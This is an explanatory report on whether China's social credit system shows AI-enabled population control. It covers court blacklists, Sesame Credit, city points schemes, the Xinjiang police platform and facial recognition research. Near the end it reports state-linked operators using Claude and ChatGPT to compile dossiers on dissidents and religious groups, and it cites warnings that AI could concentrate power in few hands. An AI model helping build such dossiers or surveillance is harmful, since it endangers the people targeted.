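# China's social credit system as an example of AI surveillance: the argument and its accuracy

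## The argument and the system it describes

China's social credit system (社会信用体系, *shehui xinyong tixi*) is the Chinese government's umbrella term for policies that record and enforce financial, legal and contractual compliance by companies, people and public bodies. Many agencies and local governments run parts of it, under a national plan from 2014. Abroad, people usually take the phrase to mean a single score that AI computes for every Chinese citizen from camera footage, purchases and online posts, and that determines what the person may do. Politicians, journalists and writers on AI cite this score as proof that a state can already use AI to score and control a whole population, and they present it as a warning to other countries. In this report, "the dystopia argument" refers to that reasoning.

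People who make the argument rarely lay it out in steps. Vincent Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, an analysis for the China research institute MERICS, gathered a few specimens from parliamentary debates in Europe and from online commentary. "If your score drops to 950, you will be subject to re-education," ran one. Another called social credit "the beginning of slavery, complete control, and the disappearance of all freedoms". Taken apart, the argument has four factual premises:

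1. The Chinese state gives every citizen a score.
2. AI computes the score from cameras, purchases and online activity.
3. The score decides who may travel, whose children get into which schools, and who gets a loan.
4. The score enforces political conformity.

People who use this argument draw two conclusions from these claims. The first is that AI-enabled control of a population already exists, so there is no longer any need to argue about whether it is possible. The second is that democracies must ban such systems before something similar develops at home. The second conclusion has had effects. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some forms of social scoring, and China itself joined a United Nations pledge against using AI for it, which Brussee supposes puzzled many of the critics.

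Some of these premises can be true while others are false. For example, a court can keep debtors off aeroplanes with just a list of names, in which case something like the third premise holds but the first fails. Clerks could score a population on paper, so only the second premise makes this an argument about AI. The fourth distinguishes political control, such as barring someone from travel for a critical post, from ordinary law enforcement, such as barring someone for an unpaid court debt, even if the penalty is the same. The second conclusion also assumes that a comparable system could become established in a democracy and that a legal ban would cover it. Both assumptions need their own arguments.

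### Who makes the argument

Mike Pence, then US vice president, used the argument in *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, a speech at the Hudson Institute in Washington in October 2018. He said that China's rulers aimed to have in place by 2020 "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". He called it the "Social Credit Score", a name that assumes the first premise, and quoted a line from what he described as the programme's official blueprint, about letting the trustworthy "roam everywhere under heaven" while the discredited can hardly take a step. The passage covers the first, third and fourth premises. It does not mention artificial intelligence, although Pence had just accused China of building an unparalleled surveillance state.

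George Soros (2019) brought AI into the argument three months later at Davos. In *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum*, he warned of the instruments of control that machine learning could give repressive regimes, with social credit as his main example. He said the Chinese state would combine everything it knows about a person in one central database, algorithms would use it to judge whether the person threatens the one-party state, and officials would treat the person accordingly. Soros never mentioned a score, and he conceded that the system was "not yet fully operational". He also departed from the usual remedy, calling for open societies to regulate the companies that make such instruments and for the United States to crack down on the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE. The next day, Fortune (2019) reintroduced the idea of a score when it explained Soros's reference by comparing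 social credit to a financial credit rating, with travel and jobs at stake instead of loan rates.

Writers on AI tend to give the example only a sentence or two, as part of a larger worry. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of Harari's history of information networks, is typical. It says Harari foresees Western populations living under social credit systems in which algorithms monitor behaviour and rate people for conformity. It then adds, "China already enforces just such a system," in the reviewer's words rather than a quotation from Harari. The review also says that in Iran, cameras with facial recognition identify women who break the hijab rules and send warnings to their phones within seconds. If that account is right, Iran would support the first conclusion better than the sentence about China does, because its system links a camera, an algorithm and a penalty without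 needing a score.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, cites "a social credit system" in its discussion of the concentration of power, as an example of how combining data could give a state unprecedented control over behaviour. The claim is hedged with "could" and refers to "a" system without naming a country, though most readers will take it to mean China's.

By 2026 the popular version had dropped such caution and described the system as already working, whereas Pence and Soros had spoken of a plan. Nesterenko (2026) gives nearly the whole argument in two paragraphs of *Китай, де за вами стежать навіть сміттєві баки* ("China, where even the rubbish bins watch you"), an article for a Ukrainian television site. According to the article, the Communist Party judges the reliability of each citizen round the clock, using one giant database that combines AI street cameras,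 bank transactions and online behaviour. In this account, blood donors, volunteers and people who show loyalty to the authorities move faster through medical queues or pay less for utilities. People lose points for jaywalking, debts, long sessions of video games and careless comments online. A low rating automatically blocks them from buying air and high-speed rail tickets, and good schools may turn away the children of "unreliable" families.

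Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, made a more guarded case in an October 2026 study on combining AI with the rating schemes that Chinese administrators use. According to IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), Lin argued that these schemes use data mining to turn people's online and offline activities into scores, which officials use to assess risks and predict behaviour. The ratings can affect treatment in healthcare, lending and access to government programmes, even though they may not seem to affect anyone's legal rights. Lin warned that without strict rules on data and real oversight, detailed profiles could turn a tool for managing risk into one for watching behaviour. Lin also saw benefits, citing a platform in Anhui province that uses shared databases to find poor households and get welfare to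 them. The study supports the second premise only as a forecast, and it counts against the first, because Lin describes a variety of separate systems run by agencies and local authorities, with only a limited number of cities rating their residents.

Not every warning about AI and dictatorship rests on social credit. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, has a section on the concentration of power that mentions neither social credit nor China. According to the section, totalitarian governments have always needed millions of willing functionaries to watch everyone else, but AI could process the information for them, so that an ever smaller group could hold complete control. Such regimes might also last longer, because many earlier ones fell at moments of weakness such as the death of a dictator, and AI has no natural lifespan.

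Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, starts from Chinese surveillance as a whole. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), says that China's government is autocratic and "operates a high-tech surveillance state". The Decoder lists the four tools of repression that worry Amodei in that essay: swarms of autonomous weapons, AI-powered mass surveillance, propaganda that works on one person for years, and AI that advises rulers on strategy. His later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns that an AI built for surveillance could infer "the innermost details of every citizen's life" from widely available data, and proposes that the United States stop its agencies from buying such data in bulk. It does not mention social credit. Arguments of this kind would hold even if all four premises about social credit were false, because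 they depend on what AI can do and how police forces use it.

People outside China also use the example against their own governments. In October 2026, Christine Lee's *Claim 'social credit' points needed for social media is bogus*, written for the Australian news agency AAP, examined online posts claiming that Australia would soon require a social credit score, tied to digital ID, to use social media. The posts relied on a 2021 news report about a parliamentary committee's recommendation that the government had since abandoned.

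### From credit reports to the Planning Outline

The system began as a response to a lack of credit histories. Most people in China had none, because far fewer of them borrowed than in richer countries. Brussee writes that in the early 2000s Chinese planners were inspired by credit-scoring practices abroad, such as FICO, the score that American lenders use, and Schufa, its German counterpart. The State Council, China's top government body, first mentioned a social credit system in public in 2007. In 2014 it issued the Planning Outline for the Establishment of a Social Credit System, which covered the years to 2020 and is probably the source of Pence's date.

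Accounts of what the Planning Outline proposed differ, though the text is public. *Cybernetic Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics*, an essay in the Australian magazine *Arena*, says the State Council proposed giving every citizen a numerical score of trustworthiness, computed from traces of everyday life in central databases. Jeremy Daum, a lawyer who runs the site China Law Translate, writes in *Untrustworthy* that neither the Outline nor any other high-level legal authority on social credit mentions a social credit score. Brussee agrees about the Outline, but also found that in late 2016, two years after it, the State Council said it would "explore the establishment of a personal integrity score management system". That statement qualifies Daum's wider claim and is the nearest thing to official support for the first premise. However, the State Council promised only to explore such a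 system, and the schemes that followed were local points systems for residents in a few dozen places.

Daum divides the system into three parts, and this division explains much of the confusion about it. The first is financial credit reporting, which many countries have and which estimates whether a borrower will repay. The second is administrative enforcement. Regulators blacklist serious violators in their own industries, and agreements between agencies let one restrict a person or company that another has blacklisted. A firm that sells tainted food, for example, may have trouble getting a licence to trade securities. The third is moral education, which consists of campaigns to teach honesty and integrity. The local points systems belong here because they use the same language of "personal integrity". A fraud conviction would matter in all three parts, but they have separate aims, methods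 and even vocabularies.

The data is also more ordinary than the second premise implies. Daum describes the inputs as public records that government offices create anyway, such as permits, licences and administrative penalties. Social credit collects these under each person's or organisation's identification number and publishes some of them for a limited time. Daum grants that this makes tracking easier. He does not think it much expands what the government collects, although he calls China a surveillance state whose police face few restraints.

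Treating the three parts as one system produces something very like the dystopia argument. The idea of a score comes from financial credit, the penalties from enforcement, and the model citizen from moral education. Each element is real, but no Chinese agency has combined them into a single system that covers the population.

### How the single score arose

Careful observers also expected company scores and government pilots to merge. *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an essay in the *Made in China Journal* from about 2018, mocks *The Economist* for headlines such as "China Invents the Digital Totalitarian State" and warns readers not to confuse the two. Yet it also says the coming national system will rate individuals using big data on their economic and social behaviour. It is hard to blame newspapers for making the same forecast as scholars who were trying to calm the alarm.

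The score that most foreign reports had in view belonged to a company. Ant, the financial affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched Sesame Credit (also called Zhima Credit) in January 2015, after the People's Bank of China, the central bank, had chosen eight private companies to run pilots in personal credit reporting. Users opted in. Each received a number between 350 and 950, which an undisclosed formula computed from five kinds of information:

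- the user's record of payments and debts;
- the user's ability to fulfil contracts;
- how complete and accurate the user's personal details were;
- the user's behaviour and preferences online;
- the online characteristics of the user's friends.

Most of the data came from shopping on Alibaba's sites and from payments through its Alipay app. A high score brought easier loans from Ant, and sometimes a hotel room or a hired bicycle without a deposit. On this scale, incidentally, the citizen whose score "drops to 950" has full marks. (The speaker may have been thinking of some city's points system.)

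Sesame Credit was easy to mistake for the state's own score. It appeared half a year after the Planning Outline, which set out plans up to 2020. It gave individuals a number, had the central bank's permission, and used official identity records among its sources. The word *xinyong* covers both creditworthiness and trustworthiness, so the company and the government were using one term for two projects. Ant's managers also talked rather like officials. Lucy Peng, the chief executive, promised that Sesame Credit would make sure "the bad people in society don't have a place to go", which is close to the slogan that Pence later read out in Washington. In August 2016, the introduction to ChinaFile's *Is Big Data Increasing Beijing's Capacity for Control?* (2016), a discussion among specialists, covered government credit scoring and the sharing of company data in a single sentence. Two months later,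 the British television series *Black Mirror* released "Nosedive", in which people rate one another out of five on their phones and a woman's falling average costs her a seat on a plane. The episode gave audiences a picture to go with the reports, although it has nothing to do with China.

The central bank eventually refused Sesame Credit a licence and let the other seven pilots lapse. The score was officially meant to assess creditworthiness, but the data showed no statistically significant link between its measures and whether users repaid their loans. Sesame Credit continued as a loyalty programme for Alibaba's customers. Alibaba's technology director once suggested in an interview that people who played video games for too many hours might count as less trustworthy, and newspapers around the world reported the remark as a rule of the state's system. Sesame Credit never adopted any such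 measure, but Nesterenko's list of punishable offences still includes long gaming sessions, eleven years after the launch.

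## Blacklists and city scores in practice

The third premise is correct that the Chinese state keeps people off aeroplanes. It does this mainly through a blacklist of judgment defaulters (失信被执行人), which the Supreme People's Court put online in October 2013. Courts list people and companies that fail to obey a judgment, usually an order to pay money, despite being able to. Before the list existed, a creditor could win a case and never be paid, because the loser could carry on as normal in another city.

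### One debtor's path through the list

Suppose a builder in Nanjing owes a supplier 200,000 yuan, about $29,000, for cement. The supplier sues and wins, the builder misses the payment deadline, and the supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment. The court orders the builder to declare what the firm owns and can search for property the builder leaves out. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) reports that courts work with more than ten agencies, including the police ministry, the central bank and the aviation regulator, to trace defaulters and their assets. The court can also issue a consumption restriction order, which forbids spending on what Chinese law treats as luxuries.

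None of this puts the builder on the blacklist yet. For that, the court must find one of six kinds of conduct, which Yinchuan's city government, in *严重失信主体名单汇总* ("Summary of lists of serious violators"), copied from the 2024 national list of penalties:

- refusing to carry out a judgment despite being able to;
- obstructing enforcement with forged evidence, violence or threats;
- evading enforcement through sham lawsuits or by hiding or transferring assets;
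- breaking the rules on declaring assets;
- breaking a consumption restriction order;
- refusing without good reason to carry out a settlement reached during enforcement.

Every item is something a debtor did in a particular case. There is no points threshold, and the builder's shopping, friends and opinions do not count. The other national blacklists in the same summary also work this way. They cover, for example, people who refuse conscription, employers who withhold migrant workers' wages, and companies that fail for three years to publish required information. Each list has its own legal basis and responsible authority.

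Courts are not supposed to blacklist debtors who cannot pay. Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature in the *Supreme People's Court Work Report* (最高人民法院工作报告) of March 2026 that courts do not list people who have no property to seize. Debtors who are willing to pay and may still be able to can get a grace period, or a form of seizure that lets a business keep using its assets. Zhang gave the example of a food supplier in Anhui that owed nine million yuan, kept trading under a settlement and paid in full. An annual report to legislators is unlikely to include cases that went wrong.

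If the court does list the builder, it publishes the name and a partly obscured identity number. The builder can no longer buy tickets for flights or high-speed trains, stay in luxury hotels, or pay for a costly private school for the children. China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018) adds that listed people may not serve as company executives. Airlines and railways enforce the travel ban by checking identity cards and passports against the list, which takes a database lookup and no judgement of anyone's character. Technology firms have a similar role, according to an interview with Shazeda Ahmed, who was then studying the system as a doctoral candidate at Berkeley (Stanford HAI, *HAI Fellow Shazeda Ahmed*, 2020). She said that the courts draw up the blacklists and the firms act on them when a restriction affects a service they sell.

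Some courts also use public shaming. Ahmed described a city that ran advertisements on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, showing pictures of blacklisted people and offering rewards for information about them. She had also seen news reports of cinemas showing defaulters' faces before a film, when their families and friends might be in the audience.

According to MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, only the supervising agency or court used to impose a penalty. Now other departments add their own restrictions under memoranda of understanding, the agreements between agencies that Daum described. This practice is known as joint punishment, and its principle is that someone untrustworthy in one place should face restrictions everywhere. When the offender is a company, its legal representative and the employees directly responsible can face penalties too.

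But enforcement has gaps. Cao describes a debtor named Gu in Jiangsu province who bought air and high-speed rail tickets despite the ban and took 25 trips abroad, including to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. His bank account was frozen, so he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat and made more than a hundred transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. A court eventually convicted him. If the state had the central database Soros imagined, containing everything it knows about a person, officials should have been able to detect Gu's violations much earlier.

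Our builder gets off the list through credit repair, the procedure for correcting or clearing a negative record. In the simplest case, the builder pays and the court deletes the entry. For all the national blacklists, the application goes to the body that made the listing. Once that body reports the removal, the entry must be taken down from the government's website, Credit China, within three working days. Advertisements are harder to withdraw. Ahmed noted that people in China were beginning to ask what happens when a court's notice circulates after the debtor has already paid, though she called that discussion "very niche" compared with the general enthusiasm for a method that seemed to work.

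### How many people are listed

Published totals look contradictory, largely because many of them are cumulative. China Daily reported that the court had added 10.59 million people and companies to the list by mid-2018. A year later, Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019) gave 14.5 million, along with about 27.3 million blocked plane ticket purchases and nearly 6 million blocked train ticket purchases. Although these totals include everyone who had ever been on the list, 14.5 million is still only about 1% of China's population.

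Courts made 2.457 million new listings in 2024, 23.4% fewer than the year before, while 2.821 million entries came off the list through credit repair, according to court data relayed by Webull, a share-trading platform. China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025) confirms that the net fall, about 364,000, was the first in ten years. GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025), which also relays the court's data, gives another 1.033 million new listings for the first half of 2025. Zhang's report put the fall for the whole of 2025 at 5.2% but gave no current total, so this percentage is the newest official measure of the list's size.

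Shao Changmao, a senior enforcement official at the court, called the decline a "positive signal" that enforcement and the social credit system were having an effect. Zhang's report that the share of civil judgments obeyed voluntarily rose by 2.7 percentage points in 2025 is some evidence for this. But the courts also closed 15.6% more enforcement cases that year. The Supreme People's Court's half-yearly statistics, *最高人民法院公布2026年上半年司法审判工作主要数据* (2026), show that they took on 6.18 million in the first half of 2026, another rise of about 10%, so unpaid judgments are evidently not becoming rarer. Much of the decline is more likely due to judges listing a smaller share of the debtors who come before them, as one would expect from their instructions on grace periods and debtors without assets.

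The figures also do not show that blacklisting makes people pay. By mid-2018, 2.46 million people, less than a quarter of those listed, had complied, and some of them would have paid anyway. Ahmed said she did not know whether the system worked. She had only recently received ethical approval to interview people on the blacklists, and the pandemic kept her out of China, so she based her account on her other research into courts and companies rather than on the experience of those listed.

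MERICS made the most useful attempt to measure the blacklists from outside. Its researchers collected 1,456 documents that national and provincial authorities issued between 2003 and 2020, and about a thousand more from cities. They also compiled data on blacklistings in 28 "model cities", which the government selected in 2018 and 2019 as test beds for the whole country. Just over 700,000 people and companies were blacklisted there, equal to 0.5% of the cities' combined population. Between 70% and 90% of the listings were for judgment default.

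The first number divides a count that includes companies by a population of people, so it overstates the share of individuals. Poor record-keeping could make it too low. MERICS reports that only 10 to 25% of the records for various sectoral blacklists reached the central social credit databases. If city records had similar gaps, the true number of listings would be higher, and the share for judgment default would be lower, because the courts keep the best records. Even with these corrections, the half a per cent figure would not indicate a system that scores everyone.

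### The cities that did keep score

The best evidence for the first premise comes from local government. In 2010 Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, gave its residents 1,000 points each and graded them from A to D. Residents lost points for drunk driving, unpaid loans, and petitioning higher authorities in ways the county considered illegal. High scorers could hope for advantages at work or in public housing. The county was therefore scoring people partly for political behaviour four years before the Planning Outline. Chinese newspapers attacked the scheme, and one compared it to the "good citizen" certificates that the Japanese army issued during its wartime occupation.

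Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, later built the best-known of these local points systems, or city scores. Its adult residents also started with 1,000 points, and the city graded them from AAA down to D. A traffic ticket took off five points, and recognised good deeds added points. Residents in the top grade could hire bicycles without a deposit and got a discount on winter heating. Foreign reporters went to Rongcheng because they could see a working system there, and it was easy to assume that the rest of China would soon have similar ones.

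Most of the bolder plans were never carried out. Suzhou planned to work with gaming platforms to lower the scores of people who played too much, but the cooperation never happened. Weihai left jaywalking, red-light offences and parking fees out of its score. In 2019 the central authorities, fearing overreach and a public backlash, told cities that they could use scores to reward people but not to punish them. By the time of the MERICS study, schemes that had tried to steer behaviour beyond what the law requires had either closed or become voluntary.

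What remained resembled an airline's loyalty programme, in the researchers' comparison, and few people joined. The numbers that MERICS gathered were these:

| City | Users | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Xiamen | 210,059 | about 5% |
| Wuhu | 60,000 | 1.5% |
| Hangzhou | 1,872,316 | 15% |

Few people used their accounts regularly. The cities applied different criteria, so a score from Xiamen could not be used in Hangzhou, although some cities had agreed to convert one another's scores. Ahmed found that the local schemes considered factors such as tax and social insurance payments, and that a good record might speed up a licence application. She said most people in these cities did not know the schemes existed. In an April 2019 ChinaFile essay, she complained that she rarely came across an article on social credit without several factual errors.

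The first premise still has some basis in the schemes in Suining and Rongcheng. Local officials in China designed schemes to score everyone and put at least two of them into operation. Chinese newspapers and the central government then objected.

### When officials stretch the meaning of credit

Most listings are for unpaid debts, but that is not enough to dismiss the fourth premise, that the system enforces political conformity. MERICS notes that social credit serves to enforce all of China's laws and regulations, and these include censorship rules. A regulator can therefore punish speech while applying the system as written. The only organisations exempt from the system are those of the Communist Party.

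Officials have also gone beyond the written rules. In 2020 schools in Inner Mongolia introduced a compulsory curriculum taught in Mandarin, and when parents withdrew their children in protest, authorities threatened to blacklist them. This is the clearest case of social credit being used against dissent. There is evidence only of threats, not of actual listings, but a threat can be enough to make parents send their children back. In Anqing, one of the 28 model cities, the authorities blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient. Other cities blacklisted people for not wearing a mask. Several Chinese news outlets criticised such decisions as arbitrary and unrelated to credit.

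Some schools have also abused the blacklist. The ban on sending debtors' children to costly private schools is justified on the grounds that the money for the fees is owed to the creditor. But some state schools also refused places to children whose parents were on the list, which punished the children without benefiting the creditor. This is probably the factual basis for the claim that good schools turn away the children of "unreliable" families, though the schools refused them because a parent was on a court list, not because of a low rating.

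Vague local rules make this easier. Ningbo's environmental blacklist covered any violation that the department "believes" it should cover, and organisations that the media had criticised and that had not fixed the problem. Penalties can be disproportionate even where the rule is clear. In 2019 a court in Wuhan barred someone from leaving the country over a debt of 593.55 yuan, less than $100. Companies that have failed to pay a fine of 600 yuan can end up on the same blacklist as firms that have defaulted on billions. In a survey that MERICS cites, 83.9% of respondents feared being blacklisted without knowing it.

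### Chinese lawyers' objections and the rules since 2020

Many of these abuses go back to a long-running dispute among Chinese scholars over how much "credit" covers beyond the ability to repay a loan. Shanghai's 2017 social credit regulations defined it as a person's compliance with legal and contractual obligations, so almost any breach of any law can become a credit matter. MERICS cites Chinese scholars who criticized how little control there was over many parts of the system. One of them, Lin Junyue, worked on early designs of the system around the turn of the century.

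Joint punishment has drawn the sharper legal criticism. Shen Kui, a professor of public law at Peking University, argued in 2019 that restrictions on people's rights need a basis in law, and that a memorandum between departments does not provide one. Shen also objected to penalties with no reasonable connection to the offence. The flight ban on our builder passes that test fairly well, since money spent on air travel could go to the supplier. The connection between a tainted food conviction and a licence to trade securities is much less obvious. Defenders of joint punishment usually reply that court orders are hard to enforce and that the threat of wide restrictions makes people comply. That reply addresses whether joint punishment is effective, but not whether it has the legal authority Shen says it needs.

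The central government has accepted some of the criticism of the system. In December 2020, State Council guidance narrowed the definition of "severe untrustworthiness". According to MERICS, an offender must have seriously broken the law and also endangered health and safety, disrupted the market or failed in a national defence duty. A year later, the state planning agency and the central bank issued two national catalogues, one listing what authorities may record as public credit information and the other listing the penalties they may impose. The catalogues were meant to stop local officials from inventing their own categories or penalties.

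A general law has been slower to arrive. The planning agency published a draft for comment in November 2022. The Chinese government's *2024—2025年社会信用体系建设行动计划*, its action plan for those two years, still called for speeding up the law's passage. The plan also promised regular updates to the catalogues and legal protection for people's credit information. But it also called for more blacklist rules in fields that already had a legal basis, lists with greater "deterrent force", and an information network covering every person and organisation in the country. The network would hold files rather than scores, but its intended reach is as wide as critics fear.

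In March 2025 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a guideline of 23 measures, which kept penalties limited to those in the catalogues and called for a uniform system of credit repair. A State Council plan that June sorted negative records into minor, ordinary and serious. Authorities need not publish minor records. Ordinary records stay public for three months to a year, and serious ones for one to three years.

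The financial regulator's new blacklist rules, in force since 1 October 2026, follow the same approach. They set three grounds for listing: obtaining loans by fraud, obtaining an official licence by deceit or bribery, and losing an operating licence as a penalty (Economic Information Daily, 2026, *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台*, "Rules on lists of serious violators issued"). The regulator must warn people before it lists them and hear their objections. After a year, those listed can apply for early removal if they meet three conditions. The rules leave joint punishment unchanged, and Dong Ximiao, an economist at a consumer finance company, described it to the newspaper as their core.

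Lou Feipeng, a researcher at the Postal Savings Bank, expected banks to use the list in every lending decision and expected it to constrain the careers of people who work in finance for life. If Lou is right, early removal from it will help people less than one would expect from the rules, because a bank that has turned someone down can still take the original reason into account.

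## AI surveillance in China and its relation to social credit

The second premise of the dystopia argument, that AI computes a person's standing from cameras, purchases and online activity, is mostly false of the social credit system, whose blacklists and city scores need little computing power. The Chinese police, however, do combine cameras, facial recognition and personal data. Policing therefore supports the first conclusion, that AI-enabled control of a population already exists, better than social credit does.

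### Spreadsheets and human decisions

MERICS described social credit as the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring programmes, in findings from 2021 that it updated in May 2022. Officials in the 28 model cities gathered much of the information themselves, often using tools no more advanced than Excel or the messaging app WeChat. Some cities shared their records by occasionally uploading a spreadsheet, sometimes as an image. Many cities claimed to hold over a billion pieces of information, but the researchers found that even model cities produced at most one or two items of real credit data per resident, which is too little for an algorithm to infer much about anyone's character.

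A 2020 report by the research firm Trivium China estimated that only 10 to 25% of sectoral blacklist records reached the central databases. The government has since pressed agencies to share more records, so the percentage may well be higher today.

China revised its Administrative Penalties Law in January 2021, and Article 41 now calls for humans to evaluate evidence that officials collect digitally. Administrative penalties make up a large part of social credit files, so MERICS took the article as a sign that Beijing did not want automation in social credit. That is a lot to infer from the article, since an official who must check a camera's evidence can still use the camera, and one with hundreds of cases a day may approve them all.

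Newer research also describes the system as a patchwork. Szwajnoch (2025), in *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance*, studied how ministries and local governments built it within a fragmented bureaucracy. Szwajnoch examined local scores, including one for households in Caihe and points-based evaluations of teachers in Lishui, and treats them as attempts to solve particular problems rather than to build comprehensive surveillance. This fragmentation rules out the central database described in the popular account, although a single office can still automate its own list.

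### How the police platform in Xinjiang works

Police surveillance is most extensive in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The main system police use there is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (一体化联合作战平台), which gathers data on residents and flags people for officers to investigate. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered it. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, which Human Rights Watch published in May 2019, describes the November 2017 version of the app. The researchers had no password and never saw the central system working, so they could establish what officers had to do in the app but not much about the computation behind it.

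Officials enter some of the data into the app during home visits, on the street and in the "political education" camps, including a person's height, blood type, political affiliation and religious status. The platform collects the rest automatically, from sources such as cameras, some with facial recognition, and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. It also tracks electricity use and parcels. Petrol stations record number plates and require drivers to swipe their identity cards. At some checkpoints, gates that people take for ordinary identity checks also collect their phones' identifying numbers.

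The platform then sends officers alerts about people, vehicles or events that depart from what the authorities consider normal. Reasons for an alert include:

- a phone, identity card or vehicle that the system can no longer track;
- a driver who buys petrol for a car registered to someone else;
- unusually high electricity use;
- a stay abroad that the authorities consider too long;
- a relative who has obtained a new phone number.

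During these investigations, the app also prompts officers to record whether a person uses any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, such as WhatsApp and many virtual private networks.

For an electricity alert, the officer sees the dates and the meter reading, goes to question the resident, and picks a reason from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation. The officer then records whether the police should investigate further. The app's code contains three possible instructions for people the system recognises at a checkpoint: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

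Former residents, whose names have been changed, described the results to Human Rights Watch. Alim set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall after several weeks in police detention, and officers told him to stay away from public places. Inzhu's husband was visiting from abroad when officials found WhatsApp on his phone, and they later took him to a camp. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million people in such camps.

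A person listed for defaulting on a court judgment can look up the listing, learn the reason for it and pay what they owe. Alim could not find out what information the platform held about him or contest it, and much of what the platform flags is not a crime under Chinese law.

It is less clear how much of this was AI. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate", and could not tell how far the central system used more advanced analysis. Facial recognition helped to identify people, but officers did the questioning. Since 2014 the authorities had also sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch households. The app's scores measure how well officials perform their tasks.

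Xinjiang's regional government used AI to help control the population, and it needed an enormous workforce to do so. This supports the first conclusion for Xinjiang, although the government did not use a score of the kind described in the first premise.

### Cameras and databases in the rest of China

Human Rights Watch considers Xinjiang's systems particularly intrusive, but says their basic designs resemble those of systems the police are planning or using throughout China. The best known of these nationwide systems are Skynet, a police camera programme that began in the cities, and Sharp Eyes, which extended camera coverage to the countryside. According to *Rule of Trust*, a 2018 law review article by Chen, Lin and Liu, Sharp Eyes uses facial recognition cameras and shares what they capture among police forces. The article also describes a "Police Cloud" that reportedly links medical histories,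 supermarket memberships and delivery records to people's identity numbers. This police database is much closer to the one Soros described at Davos than anything in the social credit system.

These systems have some of the same defects as social credit. MERICS reported that cameras covered almost the whole country by 2021, but that inconsistent standards made it hard to connect systems in different regions. When someone drops out of tracking, officers using the Xinjiang app can choose "has left Xinjiang" from the menu, a small sign that the platform cannot follow people into the next province.

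### Whether facial recognition reduces unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much owning cameras helps the Chinese state control people. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, and matched them with 28,023 contracts that police and other security bodies had signed with facial recognition companies. The contracts include some for Skynet and some for a "Bright Transparency Project", apparently another translation of Sharp Eyes. In one contract from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

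The economists first showed that police buy more of this technology in the quarter after unrest. This creates a problem for any simple comparison, because the places with the most facial recognition will also be the places with the most trouble. They got around it by using the weather. Some conditions make protest more likely, particularly on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, and no police department can choose them. The question then is whether the same weather produces less unrest where the police already have more AI. In simplified form, the model for each prefecture (the level of government below the province) and quarter is:

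unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather) + controls

"AI" is the stock of police contracts up to the previous quarter, and "weather" measures how far conditions favoured unrest. If facial recognition dampens unrest, c should be negative. All the variables are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely values typically vary. In the baseline estimate, b is 0.92 and c is −0.23. For each unit of favourable weather, unrest rises by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of AI and by 0.69, about a quarter less, in one with a stock one standard deviation higher. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the same calculation lowers the effect of weather from 0.91 to 0.34. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

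AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies made no clear difference either, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run local governments. However, unlike the weather, the AI purchases were not random. A police department that buys facial recognition may also recruit informers or put pressure on employers, and Beraja and colleagues could check for only some of these other measures, such as police hiring. The baseline estimate is also fairly imprecise. It is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level, though the combined effect of AI and cameras is significant at 5%. Beraja told MIT News that the technology seems "effective in chilling unrest". This is a reasonable reading, but he and his colleagues warn in the paper against crediting AI with most of China's political stability.

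### Language models in policing and censorship

The Xinjiang app and the unrest data predate today's language models. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examined what has changed since, using procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and the researchers' own tests of Chinese models. It found that AI now does much of China's online censorship, scanning huge volumes of posts and deleting banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell such tools to smaller companies. But more than a hundred job advertisements for censors showed that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement.

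Ryan and colleagues also report that the government is deploying AI in policing, courts and prisons, with the company iFlyTek as a major supplier of systems based on language models. Beijing is pressing courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences, but this does not show how often judges follow the recommendations. The state is still developing tools to monitor public sentiment in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and has begun testing some.

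American AI companies have reported that people apparently linked to the Chinese state used their models for surveillance. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) summarises a September disclosure by Anthropic about a suspected Chinese intelligence operation that used its Claude models from December 2025 to August 2026. The operators had Claude write dossiers and daily briefings on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations and followers of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. Other users with links to Chinese police and state security targeted organisers of Tiananmen Square commemorations. OpenAI had earlier reported that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents. Many of these targets live outside mainland China, so the cases provide little evidence about control of the population at home. They do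 show the change that Hendrycks and co-authors feared, in which AI takes over the work of compiling files that occupied so many officials in Xinjiang.

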